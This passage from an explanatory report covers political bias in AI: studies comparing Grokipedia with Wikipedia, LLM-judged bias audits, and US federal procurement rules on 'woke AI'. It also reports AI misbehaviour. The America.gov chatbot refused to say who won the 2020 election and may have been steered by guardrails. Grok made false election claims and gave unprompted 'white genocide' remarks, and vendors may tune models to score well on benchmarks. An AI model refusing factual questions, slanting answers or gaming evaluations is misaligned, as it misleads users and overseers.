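Grokipedia is easier to test than Grok because its text is stable and most of its entries have a counterpart on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) made the most complete comparison in *What did Elon change?*, the Cornell Tech study that counted Grokipedia's Wikipedia notices. In the days after the launch, they downloaded 883,858 articles, 99.8 percent of the site, and matched them by title with Wikipedia's articles as of 28 October 2025.

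The researchers cut each article into overlapping passages and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and a similarity score near 1 means two passages are nearly identical in content. Entries with the Wikipedia notice scored 0.90 on average against their Wikipedia counterparts, and entries without it scored 0.77. Some entries without the notice were also straight copies. The one on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

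Grokipedia differed most from Wikipedia on political subjects. Triedman and Mantzarlis found an average similarity of 0.73 for 2,056 entries on subjects that Wikipedia classes as controversial, compared with 0.82 for the rest. About 93 percent of these entries lacked the notice, compared with 44 percent across the whole site. Entries on biography, history and politics were also mostly rewritten, while those on science, technology and sport stayed closer to Wikipedia. This looks like a choice about where to spend effort, although the study can't show who made it or why.

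Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them are ones that Wikipedia's editors trust:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
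| Citations to sites with high scores from outside raters | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows measure Grokipedia against a list that Musk's allies call biased, so a critic of Wikipedia could read them as evidence that Grokipedia is free of Wikipedia's rules. The last row matters more because it uses scores that other researchers combined from several expert ratings of news sites, and it shows the same pattern. Most citations on both sites have no rating. Grokipedia does better on academic sites, which make up 19 of its 100 most-cited sources, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

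Some of Grokipedia's citations are hard to defend. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, a tiny share of its total citations, while Wikipedia never cited it. Grokipedia also linked 1,050 times to shared conversations between X users and Grok, the assistant made by xAI, which also runs Grokipedia. One of these conversations, cited for a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, opens with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt".

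Triedman and Mantzarlis give examples of slant in Grokipedia's text but do not measure it. Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States presents a left-liberal slant as an observed fact, while Wikipedia's begins with the history of partisan newspapers. They concluded, with qualifications, that Grokipedia was both a derivative of Wikipedia and an ideological project. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia's commercial arm, but this study was not part of that job.

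Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, tried to measure slant in the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world, all of whom had served in government and had an article on both sites. Four models (Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) rated each article from −2, strongly biased against the person, to +2, strongly biased in favour. The researchers then gave each politician the nine ideology scores that political experts had assigned to the politician's party, on matters such as immigration, LGBT equality and economic policy.

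For each politician and each judge, they subtracted Grokipedia's rating from Wikipedia's and fitted the difference to the equation ΔY = α + β·x + ε, where x is the list of nine ideology scores, α is the gap for an average politician and ε is the part of the gap that the scores don't explain. Each number in β is the change in the gap when one score rises by a standard deviation and the other eight stay fixed. A positive number means that Wikipedia's rating becomes more favorable relative to Grokipedia's as that score rises.

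The judges rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's. Both sites tended to flatter politicians, but Grokipedia favoured the economic right and was harsher on social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured. The audit therefore supports part of Musk's complaint about Wikipedia, but not the idea that Grokipedia is more neutral.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Claude called only 25 percent of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek called 86.9 percent neutral. The ranking is firmer because all four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though Grok found the smallest gap. Because the researchers had taken their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia, they reran a sample without it, and about 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. But they could not remove Wikipedia from the judges' training, and models that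 have learned from millions of its articles may find its style more neutral.

Vlahos and colleagues used version 0.2 of Grokipedia, whose articles on these politicians were less than half as long as those in version 0.1, so the earlier findings may no longer fully hold. They also describe two smaller studies of version 0.1. One scored six pairs of articles and found left-leaning framing on both sites, with Grokipedia slightly to the right of Wikipedia. The other compared the introductions of 395 pairs and found similar framing overall, but more flattering treatment of US politics on Grokipedia.

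### Balance, accuracy and the neutral point

These tests use different definitions of neutrality. The Post's scoring treats an answer with arguments from both sides as balanced. The Dartmouth and Stanford study measured what Americans perceive as slanted, and found that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Vlahos and colleagues adapted Wikipedia's rule, which gives each significant view space in proportion to its support and so requires someone to decide which views are significant.

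Whether a reply counts as biased depends on whether it is compared with public opinion or with an even split between the two sides. According to Gallup, a majority of Americans have long supported the death penalty, but OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against it. A reply that gave each side equal space would still be slightly to the left of public opinion. The Post also asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini gave both sides, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. Gemini's answer was the most balanced by the Post's scoring, but many people would think worse of it for being balanced on that question. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarization at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values that matter, and worried more about harm to vulnerable people.

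OpenAI and Anthropic run their own tests, and their stated standards differ from the Post's. Anthropic says it trains Claude to "treat different political viewpoints equally" and tests for bias before every launch. By that standard, a model would help a conservative with a speech as well as it helps a liberal. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default and to help people explore different perspectives, and says it works to measure and reduce political bias. A model could do well on either standard and still take one side when limited to 30 words. The companies' replies to the Post included no scores, so readers could not compare the companies' results with the Post's. Sam Altman said in 2023 that the real solution was to let users personalise the product, since "neutral" means different things to different people. The Princeton result suggests a drawback, because personalised answers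 drift toward what the user already believes.

A political lean in a model's answers is also weak evidence of its developer's intent. Gab set out to build a conservative model, Arya, but it leaned left, so GPT's and Grok's answers can't establish what OpenAI or Musk intended. None of the tests measured whether an answer changed anyone's mind, so they are even weaker evidence of effects on voters. The size of the audience is also uncertain. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which 8 to 40 percent of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question.

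Making an assistant more politically balanced would not by itself correct its factual errors. Presenting both sides would not have fixed Grok's false claim about ballot deadlines in 2024, for example, because one side was wrong. For its May 2026 test, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For Grok the figure was nearly 52 percent, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). When ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave biased answers, those answers leaned left.

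## The federal order against "woke AI" and the contract terms that followed

The federal government needs a definition of neutrality that companies can accept in a contract and officials can enforce. It has rewritten its terms several times since 23 July 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 contains far less about ideology than the order does.

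### What the order requires

Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model asked for facts or analysis must answer truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

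That exception allows a model to write a one-sided speech if an official asks for the best case for a tariff. It also allows a company to instruct its model to favour free-market answers, provided it shows users the instruction. The order lets vendors disclose such judgments by sharing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding model weights. To that extent the neutrality principle is a disclosure rule, much like the FTC's later proposal on secret steering.

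The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. A model that leans left because of its training text does not clearly violate it, so a result like the Washington Post's would not prove a violation. An agency would also need to know what the developer did in training. A strict official could instead rely on the order's broader demand for neutral tools, and the order doesn't specify which reading applies.

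Trump limited the order to federal purchasing and wrote that the federal government should be slow to regulate how commercial AI models work. The order gives outsiders no right they could enforce against the government in court. Agencies therefore decide for themselves whether a model complies.

All the order's examples of bias are left-leaning. Besides Gemini's images, it cites a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, and another that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order doesn't mention that Grok had praised Hitler on X two weeks before Trump signed it.

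### The budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing instructions that December. Its director's memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as M-26-04, repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared the memo to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts and noted that "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order.

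M-26-04 relies mainly on documentation. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a "card" summarising the model, the system or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. If an agency wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, it can also request system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. For example, a vendor might ask the model for a speech praising a Republican senator and another praising a Democrat, then compare them. The agency can also ask whether the developer changed the model to satisfy another government's rules, which would include state laws such as Colorado's AI act.

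The memo applies to any LLM an agency buys, except for national security systems, where Vought encouraged agencies to follow it where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend one. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

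Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that this lets vendors evaluate their own models. M-26-04 sets no minimum level of detail for the cards and does not require independent evaluation. A company can also tune a model to score well on a popular benchmark. Hickok points to xAI, which released Grok 4 without a card. In a later card, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about correcting it, and the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

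In OMB's defence, the order told it to avoid "over-prescription" and leave vendors room for different approaches. Agencies can also require more than the minimum. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) calls for independent testing, including paired prompts and checks for changes in a model's behaviour over time. It also makes compliance with the principles a condition of payment. But Hickok's objection holds for agencies that require only the minimum, because a vendor's documents, like Grok's published prompts, can be a poor guide to a model's answers.

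### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, released its first draft clause on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restored DEI as the example of an ideological dogma. It also banned intentional ideological judgments but omitted the order's exception for judgments that a user requests or can readily see. On a literal reading, a company that used a slanted instruction would have broken its contract even if it had published the instruction openly.

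The draft also said that a system must not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This conflicted with the demand for neutrality, because a company's rule against endorsing candidates is a discretionary policy. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok both refused when Convovo asked them to pick a candidate, and a vendor might have had to remove this simple protection against partisan answers. After industry objections, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later contract update, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

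GSA published a revision on 17 June. It dropped both the bar on refusals and the reference to DEI (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). But it made the neutrality duty stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance, where the March version had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. The revision also listed ways in which a contractor might introduce a partisan judgment, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). A company that favoured certain websites to slant its answers would have violated the clause, even if it had never altered the model.

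Many federal contractors supply models built by other companies, and they objected that they could not promise how those models would behave. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, wrote that such contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. Palantir, a large federal contractor, wanted the whole rule withdrawn. It argued that the clause was anti-commercial, that it contradicted the Trump administration's own priorities, and that GSA had no authority to impose it across the government. Civil liberties groups partly agreed, but for different reasons. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups called the principles ill-defined and asked GSA to remove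 them.

They got most of what they wanted. In late September GSA issued a final clause as a "class deviation", a policy that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It largely removed the principles by name, along with the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The neutrality wording changed as follows:

| Stage | Neutrality wording | What the vendor must do |
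|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgments unless the user prompts or can readily see them | Comply with the principles; disclosure can satisfy the rule on judgments |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" | Supply documentation |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion"; no intentional partisan judgments, with no exception | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance |
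| GSA draft, June 2026 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas"; no intentional partisan judgments through training data, retrieval, prompts or other methods | "Ensure" compliance |
| Final clause, October 2026 | No ban on partisan judgments; priority for "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | Use "reasonable efforts" |

The final clause applies when the government buys an LLM or a product in which one is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses one internally. It overrides conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause no longer lists the principles, but contractors must still hand over related documents and testing methods on request. GSA could hardly have dropped the principles altogether, because Trump's order and M-26-04 still bind the agencies. The Department of Energy's own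 rule keeps both principles in full.

The final clause lightened the vendor's duty but gave the government more power to suspend a model. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. Under the final clause, an agency may suspend use "at any time". It may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.

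In the most pointed complaint about vagueness, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). If an employee asks why homeownership rates differ by race and the model mentions systemic racism, one official might call this social science and another ideology, particularly since Trump's order lists systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI.

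A precise definition could be worse, however, because the government would have to write down which views on disputed subjects count as ideology. The word "unsolicited" also helps, because it would clearly cover Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions but not an essay on the subject that a user had asked for. McSherry agreed that the government should test models for bias. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left officials "a little bit of room" to pressure a vendor, but much less than the drafts had.

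### What a termination would cost

The federal order makes vendors pay for decommissioning a model if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time. GSA's March draft did not cap these costs. In June, GSA added a cap that the contracting officer would set and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause sets the cap at 25 percent of the affected order.

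Suppose an agency places a $2 million order for an assistant, terminates the order for cause and spends $700,000 removing the assistant. The cap is $500,000, so the contractor pays that amount and the agency pays the other $200,000. If the removal costs only $300,000, the contractor pays all of it.

The cap would be close to zero for the promotional deals that several AI companies have signed with GSA. xAI offers Grok for 42 cents per agency. If an agency's order included the final clause and cost only that much, xAI would owe at most about 10 cents. Losing later business would be a much larger penalty.

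### Whether the government applies the rule to Grok

xAI signed its agreement with GSA in September 2025, two months after the order. It runs for 18 months, and agencies can buy Grok under it until March 2027, according to a statement by the consumer group Public Citizen that Common Dreams published. Grok is also on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform open to more than three million military and civilian staff, as Hickok notes. Some military uses may fall under the exemption for national security systems, but GSA's offer covers civilian agencies too.

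In August 2025, more than 30 groups had asked OMB to keep Grok out of federal agencies because it was biased and lacked safety testing. Axios (2025) pointed out that most of them opposed many of Trump's policies. They were using the administration's own standard against a company it favoured. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* argued that ideological slant or factual unreliability should disqualify a model under that standard.

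In October, Public Citizen (2025) and its allies sent a second letter, citing Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. They read it as an admission that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order. The remark Hickok quotes is more general. Kratsios said the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking and accurate were "pretty harsh". In February 2026, Public Citizen (2026) sent a third letter, which added Grok's exploitative outputs to the complaint and quoted Musk's description of Grok as "very dumb".

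The groups' case is stronger on truth-seeking than on neutrality. Grok has made serious factual errors, including claims about South Africa and mistakes about elections in Forum AI's test. On neutrality, the Post's and Convovo's results conflict. All this evidence comes from Grok's public versions. As Hickok complains, the public cannot see which models the companies give the government or how agencies have tested them.

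Hickok, whose organisation joined the coalition, wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action over Grok. Since then, no agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract with any company because of ideological bias. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon mainly concerned limits on how the military could use the company's models. OpenAI's GPT overwhelmingly recommended Democrats in Convovo's test, yet OpenAI has apparently faced no penalty under the order. The record suggests that nobody has enforced the rule, at least in public, despite Kratsios's warning. It does not show that the government enforces the rule against left-leaning models and spares Grok.

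### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the administration opened America.gov, a site where a chatbot built on Gemini and Grok answers questions about government. The chatbot soon contradicted the president, saying that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and describing how people had broken into the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

By the next morning, some users were getting refusals. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Lotz asked who had won in 2020, the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results", but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. The wording of a question sometimes affected the answer. Lotz was getting direct answers again by the time the article appeared that afternoon.

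David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested several innocent explanations. The questions might be close to what the model treats as too political, so chance could decide whether it answers or refuses. Gemini and Grok might handle them differently, or the site might be repeating stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could explain the pattern but said the site's guardrails might also be steering answers toward what the president or the Republican Party wants.

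The first day's answers are evidence against the idea that the administration had built a loyal chatbot. Because those answers later returned, a lasting order to hide them is unlikely, though a temporary change to the instructions is still possible. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's question about the guardrails, and the chatbot refused to reveal its instructions, but M-26-04 lets agencies request system prompts from vendors. Refusing to say who won an election fails the order's first principle, because the question has a factual answer. The administration plans to let people complete forms and applications through the site in early 2027, when a wrong answer or a refusal could leave someone without a benefit.

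### Buying software and controlling speech

The best defence of the order is that the government is a customer. A department that needs accurate summaries can insist on them, just as it can specify its payroll software, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The order does not require xAI or OpenAI to change what they offer the public.

The same model often serves both government and other customers. GSA's March draft limited the government's tests to a system "as deployed and configured for government users", and a vendor could write a separate system prompt for those users. Post-training is harder to keep separate. If a company retrains its main model to satisfy an agency, its other customers may get the retrained model too, without knowing why some answers have changed.

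In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may decide which programmes to fund but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside those programmes. A requirement that an assistant answer federal staff accurately is fairly safe under that rule. A vendor would have a much stronger case if an official threatened its contract over what the public version of its assistant said about the president.

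Conservatives have their own reason for caution, because a future Democratic administration could inherit the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", choose its own benchmarks and suspend a model that presented conservative views on gender or immigration. The final clause reduces this danger because it calls for factual accuracy from vendors and no longer bans ideological judgments, but the administration in office would still choose the tests. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" and called the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable.
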